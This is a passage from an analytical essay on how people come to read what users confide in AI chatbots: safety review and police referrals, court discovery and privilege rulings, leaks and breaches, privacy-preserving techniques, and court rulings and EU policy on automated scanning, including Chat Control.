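Cameras also record people who never used the product. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that workers in Nairobi were labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses, marking what each picture showed so that a model could learn from it. The workers said they had seen bank cards and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Meta's terms allow people to review what wearers share with its AI. A wearer could in principle have read those terms, but someone else filmed walking out of the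 shower had not agreed to them.

### Safety review and the police

Quality reviewers can work from a random sample, but safety reviewers read chats that software has flagged as alarming, so they are much more likely to see people at their worst. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process. OpenAI scans what users type and upload with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known ones. When these tools flag a chat or an account, trained staff read the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time.

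Staff read the text around a flagged message because software often misses what somebody meant. This protects people from being banned over a joke, but a false alarm can then expose far more than the message that set it off. A reviewer who opens the writer's crude remark about a boss may find the page about drinking a few lines above it.

OpenAI treats suicide differently from violence. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) said that the company was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Teenagers have less privacy from people they know. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may notify the parent when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, although the parent cannot read the chats. Since July 2026, linked parents have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates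 the teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). A fifteen-year-old who confides in a chatbot to keep something from their mother might reasonably care more about an alert to her than about contractors reading the chats.

Most of the public argument about these rules began with a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself on 10 February 2026. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it and found no "credible and imminent planning". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI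 Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, which is not a neutral source, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that roughly a dozen employees looked at the chats and some wanted to contact the police.

OpenAI spared the user a visit from the police by not referring her, but her chats were no longer private, because OpenAI's reviewers had read them months before the shooting.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that if the company found the same account today, it would refer it to the police. She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which the company's system for catching banned users who return had missed. OpenAI discovered it only after the shooter's name became public.

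### What the law should require

CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, points out that at the time of the shooting, Canada had no clear legal framework requiring AI companies to alert anyone. Companies set their own thresholds for reporting and weren't accountable to anyone if they chose badly. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted the federal government to set a threshold, paNOW reported. He argued, in part, that a company following a legal rule would be safe from complaints about privacy.

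*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, argues for a mandatory reporting law. It concedes that the police might turn up at the homes of people who have broken no law, and that a frightened person's reaction could lead to serious harm. It proposes that experts screen the material beforehand. Tumbler Ridge is the main reason people are asking for the law, but the article concedes that such a law might not have settled a case like that one, where it was unclear whether the threat was credible and imminent.

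Opponents worry about how a duty to report would affect everyone else. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, argues that a strict duty would turn AI companies into something other than technology providers, and prefers voluntary standards that the companies develop with governments, police and doctors. Advocates told The Logic (2026) that efforts to prevent another attack could expose Canadians' intimate exchanges with chatbots. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) would leave the threshold where it is for now, but would make companies publish their standards and the number of disclosures they make each year. This would let users know roughly what might lead someone to read their chats, without exposing anyone's chats, so it seems worth doing whichever side is right about the threshold.

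The bill that Canada's government introduced in June 2026 also leaves the matter unsettled. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). One advocate said its effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out.

OpenAI has been reporting people to law enforcement under its own rules, and made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the figure compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of those numbers.

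A referral can lead to a criminal sentence. In Florida, a 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded the places she often went. He received eight years' probation, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In this case, it seems justified that a person read his messages.

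*Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) describes the other, more complicated case. Over about two months, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill people and said he had offered someone money to kill him and his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, the FBI told the Brazilian authorities, and a cybercrime unit in the Ministry of Justice passed the case to the state police on 16 June. They arrested him three days later, a day before they believed he meant to act. In August a court released him after 54 days in custody because the police had not finished their investigation and prosecutors had not charged him. He has to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son.

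His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that investigators received only what he typed and none of ChatGPT's replies, Rijo reports. A violent sentence can mean something different when it answers a question than when it is read alone. OpenAI's reviewers read the messages first, then officials in two countries, and then journalists at BBC News Brasil, who quoted some of them.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations have spread in much the same way. In September, *Mother Jones* published what it said were details of them without describing its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). Even a privacy regulator may have to read people's chats to do its job. The office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner first asked OpenAI in February for its policies and the shooter's specific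 interactions with its software, and in September ordered the company to hand over the material. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Why most of the people flagged are harmless

False alarms are a bigger problem here than for the insurer that scanned its customers' messages, because dangerous people are much rarer than people with a drinking problem. In a hypothetical example, a company screens 10 million users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is planning serious violence. Its software catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

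| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users screened | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged, and read by a person | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,910 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the people whose chats reach a reviewer are dangerous. The rest might be novelists, people who swear when they are angry, or students writing an essay about a massacre. Each of them loses some privacy so that the company can find the 90 dangerous people.

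The number of harmless people whose chats are read rises steeply as the software catches more dangerous ones. If the company made its software more sensitive, so that it caught 95 of the 100 but flagged 0.2% of everyone else, reviewers would read about 10,000 more harmless people's chats to find five more dangerous people. Some would think that worthwhile, since a single attacker can kill eight people. But people who hear that the software is 95% accurate imagine a different trade-off.

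Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they correctly dismiss 99% of the harmless cases in the table and refer 72 of the 90 dangerous ones to the police. They would also refer about 100 harmless people, who would make up more than half of all referrals. Those people would face police attention as well as a stranger reading their chats.

Neither OpenAI nor its critics have published real figures to replace these invented ones. The 200 referrals a quarter are only the last step of the review process. Without knowing how many chats reviewers opened to make those referrals, nobody outside the company can say how much privacy users lost for each one.

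### Lawsuits, warrants and privilege

A judge can order a company to produce users' chats even if the company has promised not to read them. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles, and wanted users' chats as evidence of what ChatGPT had reproduced. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted and temporary chats that OpenAI had told users it would remove within 30 days. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

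In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and its fellow plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. The chats went to lawyers and experts under a court order restricting their use, which is far from publication. But the users were not parties to the case, and most had probably never heard of it. Stein distinguished their chats from secretly recorded phone calls because the users had voluntarily given the chats to OpenAI. Menges would ask whether those users understood what they were agreeing to. Removing names may also do little to hide who wrote a page that mentions a divorce and a sister.

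Investigators usually want a particular person's chats. OpenAI's policy is to require a search warrant or its equivalent before it hands over content. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known US federal warrant used to ask OpenAI to identify someone from their prompts. Agents were investigating the suspect over child abuse websites, and the suspect had mentioned some of the prompts to an undercover officer. Those prompts were harmless, and one was about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The agents wanted to know who had typed them, which shows that even a harmless request can matter later if it links an anonymous person to an account.

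The law gives some protection to what people confide in a lawyer or a doctor. In July 2025, Sam Altman acknowledged that people who discuss the same things with ChatGPT don't have that protection, and said he thought they should. American courts have begun to decide what this means for legal advice, and in February 2026 two of them reached different results.

In *United States v. Heppner*, an executive charged with fraud had used Claude to think through his defence and later sent the results to his lawyers. The judge, Jed Rakoff, let prosecutors use the documents. He ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover them because Claude is not a lawyer and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, including the government. He also ruled that a separate protection for material that lawyers prepare for a case did not apply, because the defendant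 had consulted Claude on his own initiative.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing her employer without a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The employer demanded the material, and the magistrate judge, Anthony Patti, denied the request. He relied on the legal protection for material prepared for a lawsuit, which people generally lose only if they disclose the material to their opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach their opponent. He reasoned that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", so typing into one does not disclose the material to anybody.

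The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the woman was acting as her own lawyer and the executive was not. But the judges did think about the machine differently. Rakoff focused on the company that receives the text rather than on the program, while Patti treated the company's staff as remote background figures. Patti's view is close to Posner's, but Patti's ruling kept the chats from human readers.

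### Chats that users publish by mistake

People sometimes publish their own chats without realising it. In July 2025, Fast Company found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created a link to share a chat, perhaps with a friend, and ticked a box that let search engines find it. Some of the chats discussed mental health, addiction or abuse. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately and asked search engines to drop the pages.

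A month later, Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in search results. Grok's share button had created a public web page for each one without warning users that search engines would list it. Meta's AI app had a public feed, where people that summer posted questions about their health, legal troubles and affairs, some clearly unaware that others could see them.

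This has happened to far fewer people than having a chat read by a contractor, but it may be the worst of these routes for those affected. A contractor in another country has no interest in who wrote a page about drinking. If the page is published, anyone who searches for the writer's name, town or business might find it, and the people most likely to search are colleagues, relatives and neighbours. Many users had ticked the box themselves, so companies can say that those users consented. But users who thought they were sending a link to one friend were not the source of the wider disclosure in Menges's sense.

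### Prying employees and stolen records

People who are allowed to open records can abuse that permission. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's doorbell and home camera company, of giving staff and contractors free access to customers' videos. One employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in bedrooms, bathrooms and similar places over several months. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Customers had trusted the cameras much as people trust chatbots, expecting them to keep watch without other people looking.

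People can also read chats without permission when a company's security fails. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of records that included chat histories. Early in 2026, 404 Media reported that a badly configured app called Chat & Ask AI had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. The researcher who found the messages looked at only a sample, and nobody has shown that criminals had already accessed them, so many of those users faced a serious risk but may never have had their messages read.

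Confiding in a person is not always safer than confiding in a machine. In 2020, a hacker tried to blackmail patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, with stolen notes that their human therapists had written. The thefts affected about 33,000 people. The patients were at risk because the company had protected its records badly, and they would have been no better off if a program had taken the notes. Conversations with a chatbot are nearly always stored too, unlike conversations with a friend.

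### How small chances add up

Any one of these things is unlikely to happen to a given person in a given year. But people use chatbots for many years, and old chats can remain on a server for as long as the account does. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that the chance of somebody reading the page about drinking is 0.5% a year by all routes combined. The chance that someone reads it is then about 4.9% over ten years (1 − 0.995¹⁰) and about 14% over thirty.

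The calculation assumes that each year's chance is the same and independent of the others, but the real risk is uneven. Someone who only asks for recipes may face almost no risk, while a person who writes about rage, drugs or a court case is far more likely to attract the attention of a reviewer or an investigator. Those are also the subjects people most want to keep private.

Percentages of records are also easy to misread, because reviewers can listen to a tiny share of recordings and still hear something from most regular users. In 2019, Google defended itself by saying that its reviewers listened to only about 0.2% of audio snippets. If it chose them at random, a person who spoke to the device 1,000 times in a year would on average have had two snippets reviewed, and would have had about an 86% chance of at least one.

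### The comfort of the listener and the record it leaves

These routes create a problem for anyone who recommends machines as discreet listeners. People tell a chatbot things they would hide from a person, partly because no person seems to be there. This creates a record that would not otherwise exist, and a person may later read it. People disclose more when the machine makes them comfortable, so the record contains more for someone to read. Register and colleagues describe AI agents as "a wolf in sheep's clothing", information processing with a human face.

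Users of companion apps can only partly guard against this. Chiu and Foote found that many of their interviewees felt uncertain or powerless about what the companies did with their data. A person who tells a friend a secret on social media can consider the friend and the platform separately. With a companion app, the friend and the platform are the same system, so anything a user confides to the companion also goes to the platform.

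Defenders of chatbots reply that people open very few of these records, and that deletion and limits on staff access protect the rest. The available figures partly support them. O'Leary puts the number of ChatGPT users in the hundreds of millions, and even with only 200 million, 200 referrals in a quarter would be one per million users. Most users' confessions have almost certainly never been read by a person. For many users, the realistic alternative is to tell a friend or relative, who would then certainly know the secret.

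But the referrals show little about how many chats people read for other purposes, and companies rarely publish that number. Google disclosed its 0.2% figure only after a leak. There is also little public evidence about how well limits on access work. OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Outsiders have largely had to trust such assurances, as Ring's customers did. Some companies have built technical barriers that depend less on the good behaviour of staff.

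The evidence for deletion is better, and some of it comes from the *New York Times* case, where not storing prompts protected people more than promising to delete them soon. The May 2025 order did not affect business customers whose agreements with OpenAI meant that it stored none of their prompts, because there was nothing to preserve. It did affect ordinary users who had deleted their chats and were relying on OpenAI to erase them within 30 days.

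In ordinary times, deleting a page removes most of the risk that someone will read it, even if the deletion takes 30 days to complete. If the invented 0.5% annual risk is spread evenly over the year, a page erased after 30 days has about a 0.04% chance of being read, compared with 4.9% for one kept for ten years. Deletion offers less protection if a reviewer already has a copy.

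## When a machine looks so that people need not, and how courts have judged it

The strongest argument for machine observation is that it can save people from having to look, although people can read what a machine has stored. This argument does not depend on whether machines understand anything.

Suppose a stadium guard needs to know whether a bag contains a bomb. To find out, he has to open it, and then he also learns about the antidepressants, the pregnancy test and the letter from a divorce lawyer. Anyone who wants one fact often has to learn, or be in a position to learn, many others. A phone company only needs to connect calls and bill for them, but its records may show that a customer is having chemotherapy.

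A dog trained to detect explosives smells everything in a bag, but the guard learns only whether the bag seems to contain explosives. Airport body scanners now work in a similar way. Early scanners showed American security officers a detailed picture of each passenger's naked body. After people objected, the authorities added software that turns the scan into a simple outline of a person and marks where an officer should check.

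Software could do the same for messages. A company that wants to find people planning attacks could have employees read a sample of chats, which might include the page about drinking, or it could have a program read all the chats and report only apparent threats. On the access account, if the company uses the program, the writer loses privacy only if an employee opens the page.

This comparison is too favorable to the program if nobody would otherwise have searched. Searching by hand is slow and expensive, which protects people. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on hundreds of thousands of employees and part-time informants, and a government with good software could watch people as closely for far less money. A dog at a stadium gate reduces what the guards learn about people they would have searched anyway, whereas a program that checks every message in a country mostly checks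 people whom no guard would have stopped.

### What the dog does that software may not

A machine protects privacy as the dog does only under certain conditions:

1. Its output is narrow, so people learn the fact they need and little else.
2. It leaves no store that people could read later.
3. Its purpose is fixed.
4. Someone outside the organisation can check that all this is true.

The dog meets the first three without relying on anyone's promises. It can't describe the lawyer's letter, nobody can question it about the bag next week, and it would need a lot of retraining to look for something else. Software meets them only if people design it to and don't change it later. A language model that answers "threat" or "no threat" could instead write a paragraph about the user's marriage if an engineer changed one sentence of its instructions. Outside checks therefore matter more for software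 than for dogs.

A false alarm can also undo the protection. If the dog reacts to a harmless bag, the guard opens it, much as a harmless chat flagged by mistake goes to a human reviewer.

Even a narrow answer can be harmful. A program that gave the police only the fact of whether each citizen had attended a certain protest, deleted everything else and never made a mistake would still be dangerous, because the police should not have that fact about everyone.

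### Three attempts with software

Clio, a tool Anthropic described in December 2024, is meant to show what people use Claude for without anyone having to read their chats. A model summarises each conversation, under instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few people, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private details. The person who wrote about drinking might become one of several thousand people in a group called "advice on cutting down on alcohol". Anthropic's estimate of how many Claude conversations are emotional came from Clio.

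Clio limits what analysts see, but Anthropic still keeps the original chats for as long as its ordinary rules allow. Clio also relies on models to follow instructions, and it sets no mathematical limit on what a description could reveal about one person. Anthropic's tests found very little private information in the final output, but the company ran those tests itself. Anthropic has also used Clio to act against particular users, not only to describe users in general. It found a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines and removed them, which was probably a good use of the tool.

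Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing each other their own. The simplest form splits each number into random-looking pieces. Suppose a researcher wants to know the total number of drinks two people have in a week. One has 30 and the other has 12.

- The first person's phone picks a random number below 100, say 71, and sends it to server A. It sends 59 to server B. The two pieces add up to 130, and dropping the hundred leaves 30.
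- The second person's phone splits 12 in the same way, sending 45 to server A and 67 to server B.
- Server A adds 71 and 45, drops the hundred and reports 16. Server B adds 59 and 67, drops the hundred and reports 26.
- The researcher adds 16 and 26 and gets 42, which is the right total.

Each server has received only numbers that look random. More elaborate versions of this method can in principle perform any calculation. Researchers in Estonia used one to study whether students who work during their degrees are less likely to graduate. The education ministry had the graduation records and the tax authority had the employment records, and the researchers found the answer without either agency giving them data they could read.

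This protection fails if the two servers cooperate, because they can combine 71 and 59 to recover the original number. The answer can also reveal private information, since the second person can subtract their own 12 drinks from 42 to learn how many the first person had. The method is slow, too. In 2023, researchers needed about five minutes to generate a single word or part of a word this way with LLaMA-7B, a fairly small language model. Others have since found faster methods, but the large commercial chatbots still don't work this way.

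Confidential computing is fast enough for everyday use. The server handles readable text only inside a sealed area of its hardware, which is supposed to keep out even the company that runs it. WhatsApp uses this for an optional feature that summarises unread messages. Its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the devices of the people in the conversation can read them, and an ordinary server could not summarise them. Before a phone sends the messages, it checks proof from the server's hardware of which program is running inside the sealed area. WhatsApp designed that program to return the summary and keep nothing. This is about as close as a company can get to offering observer (c), the model that keeps nothing, from its own servers.

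The seal can be broken. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from the sealed areas of recent Intel and AMD chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not whoever runs the data centre, and keeping them out is a main purpose of the seal. Proof of which program is running also doesn't show that the program is harmless. A company could seal a program that alerts the police whenever someone mentions drugs, and the hardware would correctly confirm that it was running.

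### Dogs, telephone switches and email in American courts

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since 1967, American courts have mostly asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, so they have had to decide whether a dog or a machine can intrude on such an expectation.

In *United States v. Place* (1983), federal agents in New York seized a traveller's suitcases and had a trained dog smell them. The Supreme Court said that this was not a search, because a sniff "discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics, a contraband item" and leaves everything else in the bag hidden. (The traveller won anyway, because the agents had held his bags for 90 minutes.)

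The court's reasoning depends on the dog revealing something illegal. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house to find out whether someone was growing cannabis under lamps. The court called this a search, partly because the camera could also show innocent things, such as when somebody takes a bath. By the same reasoning, a program that reported only copies of known illegal images to the police would be like the dog, while one that reported drinking problems would be more like the camera, because drinking is legal.

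The reasoning also depends on the dog being right. When the court approved dog sniffs during traffic stops in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), Justice David Souter dissented. He called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction" and cited tests in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time.

The Supreme Court had considered an actual machine in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The police, who had no warrant, asked a phone company to record the numbers that a robbery suspect dialled from home, and it did. The court held that callers can't expect these numbers to stay private, since they give them to the phone company. The court saw no difference in the company's equipment being automatic, calling it "merely the modern counterpart of the operator" who used to connect calls by hand.

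An appeals court treated automation differently in *Warshak v. United States* (2007), after the government had obtained a businessman's emails without a warrant. The court said customers kept their privacy interest in their emails even though email companies scanned messages by computer, because scanning for viruses or pornography "does not invade an individual's content-based privacy interest". A larger panel of the same court vacated this decision in 2008 for procedural reasons, so it is not a precedent. In 2010, in the businessman's criminal appeal, the court held that the government needs a warrant to read people's emails.

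The caller lost in *Smith* because the court treated a machine like a person. The businessman won in 2007 partly because the court in his case did not treat the two as equivalent. The claim that computers cannot invade privacy can therefore help the people being watched. If a program that scans a message does not invade the writer's privacy, then a company's use of that program is no reason to let the police read the message.

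*Computer Processing and the Law* (2009), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, discusses Carnivore, an FBI wiretapping system that filtered email by computer and was supposed to discard whatever a court order did not cover. Carnivore's defenders argued that the government had not searched the discarded messages. Bellovin asked what we would say if the government had used people to do the filtering. Most of us would probably say that those people had searched the messages, even if they threw them away and remembered nothing. Anyone who defends Carnivore then has to explain why software is different, and Bellovin thought this would become more important as software got smarter. The filter also once picked up email by mistake from people the order did not cover, and an agent who discarded that material threw out intercepts about Osama bin Laden with it.

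### When the NSA "collects" something

American intelligence agencies used a similar idea to define "collected." Schneier quotes a 1982 Defense Department manual under which information counted as collected only once an employee had received it for use in official duties. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, but three months later the first of Snowden's documents showed that the agency was gathering Americans' phone records in bulk.

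Clapper later compared the agency's stored data to a library where people open very few of the books, and said that collecting meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it. Schneier replied that, by this definition, a friend with thousands of books at home has collected only the ones he has read.

Even the manual's definition did not clearly support Clapper, because it also treated electronic data as collected once it had been "processed into intelligible form", which a computer can do without anyone reading the result. The Defense Department replaced that definition in 2016. Under the new one, an agency collects information when it receives it, whether or not it keeps it.

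A federal appeals court had by then rejected a version of the same argument. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the government said that the NSA had not injured people by holding their phone records unless somebody reviewed those records. The court replied that whenever the agency searched its database, its computers went through everyone's records to find the matches. It ruled that the law the NSA relied on did not authorise the programme.

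### European courts

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled both ways on whether a purely automated check interferes with a person's rights. In the states of Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein, police cameras photographed passing cars, and software compared their number plates with lists of wanted vehicles. In March 2008, the court held that the police did not interfere with a driver's rights at all if the plate matched nothing and the system deleted the record immediately and without a trace.

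In December 2018, in a case about similar cameras in Bavaria, the court expressly abandoned that view. It held that the check interferes with the rights of every driver, including those whose plates match nothing. It reasoned that the police check these drivers deliberately, because they can find the wanted cars only by checking all the others. The court also thought that people in a free society should be able to travel without the state recording them or making them show that they have done nothing wrong. It struck down parts of the Bavarian rules but did not ban the cameras, since the state can justify an interference if the purpose is important enough.

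The court changed its mind because it asked a different question, not because cameras had improved. In 2008 it asked what the police still had once the check was over, which is roughly what an access theorist would ask, but by 2018 it was asking what the state did to people by checking them, which is closer to the republican worry about unchecked power.

The European Court of Human Rights avoided choosing a single moment at which privacy is lost. *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) concerned GCHQ's interception of large volumes of international communications. The court divided this into four stages:

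1. The agency intercepts communications and keeps them for a short time.
2. Software searches them for selectors, such as an email address.
3. Analysts examine what the software has picked out.
4. The agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them.

The court held that the right to respect for private life applies at all four stages, but the interference grows from one stage to the next. It did not consider the interference at the first stage particularly significant, and it wanted the strongest safeguards at the end, where the agency learns about particular people. British law fell short partly because no body independent of the government authorised the interception, and because analysts could search for a named person without prior internal approval.

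Under this approach, officials gain much less from redefining "collect", because the law already applies before anyone reads anything. The approach also fits the common feeling that storing a message matters a little and reading it matters much more. But judges who regard the first stage as minor may approve mass interception too easily. The court did accept bulk interception in principle, and one dissenting judge accused it of opening the gates to an electronic Big Brother.

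### Scanning private messages for child abuse

The European Union is deciding whether companies may scan private messages for child sexual abuse, under a proposed law that critics call "Chat Control". The scanning can involve three quite different tasks.

The simplest kind of detection is finding copies of images already known to investigators. Software turns each image into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with a list of fingerprints of confirmed abuse images. It reports only whether there is a match, much like the dog. Finding new images is harder, because the software has to classify a picture that nobody has checked before. To detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child to abuse them, the software has to analyse conversations.

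A program that judges new pictures can do serious damage when it is wrong. In 2022, *The New York Times* reported that a father in San Francisco had photographed his small son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed the father's account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still didn't restore his account.

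The companies' own figures also suggest that the harder tasks produce more mistakes. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives these error rates for 2024:

| Company | Error rate | What the company counted as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | A match with a known image that a human reviewer did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.12% | An item or account that it restored after a user appealed |
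| Yubo, a social app | 13% | A case flagged as a new image or grooming on which moderators took no action |

Meta's figure is hard to compare with the others because it leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. In any case, nearly everything companies scan is innocent. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or roughly one in 370,000.

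### What the interim law allows

EU rules on confidential communications have covered messaging services since December 2020, so companies need an exemption to scan private messages. The first exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. The current one, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), lets companies scan voluntarily but excludes audio and anything with end-to-end encryption. In the preamble, EU lawmakers accept that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. This matches the German court's 2018 view.

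As written, the regulation comes close to requiring a machine that works like the dog. Companies may scan only to find, remove and report child sexual abuse. They must delete data immediately if they find nothing suspicious, and may keep data about suspected abuse for up to 12 months. A person must confirm a new image or a case of grooming before the company reports it. Companies must also consult a data protection authority about their technology and publish their error rates every year.

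It is less clear whether companies follow such rules. The expired exemption had similar conditions, and the European Commission found that none of the five companies that reported under it used the standard form for 2024. None said whether it had consulted a data protection authority or used the least intrusive technology available.

The regulation also allows software to scan text only if it is "not able to deduce the substance of the content of the communications" and can detect only patterns that point to abuse. The lawmakers apparently thought, much as Macnish does, that a program intrudes less if it doesn't understand what it reads. But an abuser may begin with ordinary questions about school or whether a parent is home, and a program that can't follow the conversation will struggle to distinguish him from an uncle who asks the same things. As Stanley warned, a program that understands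 less may do more harm. A good language model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the regulation seems to rule it out because it would understand the messages.

### The arguments for and against scanning

Supporters say that scanning rescues children. According to the Commission's report, investigators identified thousands of children during the two years it covers, and companies removed millions of images and videos. When the first exemption was about to lapse, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, was gravely concerned about losing material that investigators depend on, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

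Supporters can also appeal to privacy. A child in one of these pictures loses privacy every time somebody looks at it and understands what it shows. On Elliott and Soifer's theory, each person who receives the file violates the child's privacy, while the machine that checks it hardly threatens anyone's privacy by itself. This argument is strong for matching known images but weaker for detecting grooming, where the program must scan many innocent conversations and a person then reads the ones it flags.

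Some of the supporters' figures are doubtful. The EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, says in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that as many as 55,000 reports of abuse were missed every day after the exemption lapsed. That would be about 20 million a year. But according to the Commission, the main American clearing house received reports about the EU containing only 2.65 million files in 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat had also announced that they would keep scanning without the exemption, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

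Opponents object to searching everybody to find a few criminals. The German Bar Association argues that it makes no difference that the scanning is voluntary, because only the companies have a choice. It wants a judge to approve each search on the basis of concrete suspicion, and it wants the law to protect messages between lawyers and clients. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reported that by 1 December, 594 researchers had signed an open letter warning that the technology is unreliable. Their objection is stronger against software that looks for new images and grooming than against software that matches known images, where Google's reviewers overturned only 10 of 1,834 matches.

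The Commission concludes that the data are "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether scanning is proportionate, but that nothing indicates that it is disproportionate. The campaigner and former MEP Patrick Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, treats the missing data as a reason not to make scanning permanent. He has a point, because the companies and governments that want to continue scanning are the ones that failed to supply the data. But the missing data do not show that scanning fails to protect children.

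### Where the law stood in early December 2026

On 9 July, members of the European Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting the governments' text of the interim regulation. The rejection failed because at that stage it needed an absolute majority of 360, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). The members then voted to exclude encrypted messages, and the governments accepted the amended text on 23 July. France agreed to it but complained that the wording on encryption was "very broad", according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

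Negotiators still disagree about the permanent law. At least nine governments want to let companies search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants searches to target particular users, require prior approval and look only for known images. These positions appear in a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The negotiators had also provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out.

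That agreement now looks less secure. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this would allow client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on the user's own phone before they are encrypted. No company would need to store the messages to search them, so client-side scanning could meet the condition of leaving no readable store. But it would put the searching software on people's own phones, and whoever controlled the list of forbidden images could add other things to it.

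Another idea under discussion would allow voluntary scanning of everybody and also let authorities order searches. Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft calls this ridiculous, because having both mass surveillance and targeted measures is not a compromise between them. The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, though Reuter thought it far from certain that they would. If they fail, companies can go on scanning unencrypted messages under the interim regulation until 3 April 2028.

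## How AI assistants should handle personal information

A company could obey every rule about scanning and storage and still run an assistant that mentions a user's drinking in an email to the user's boss. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can reduce anyone's privacy by itself, but most of them could accept the four duties below for different reasons. Each duty falls partly on the model, which chooses what to say or open during a task, and partly on the operator, the company that runs it.

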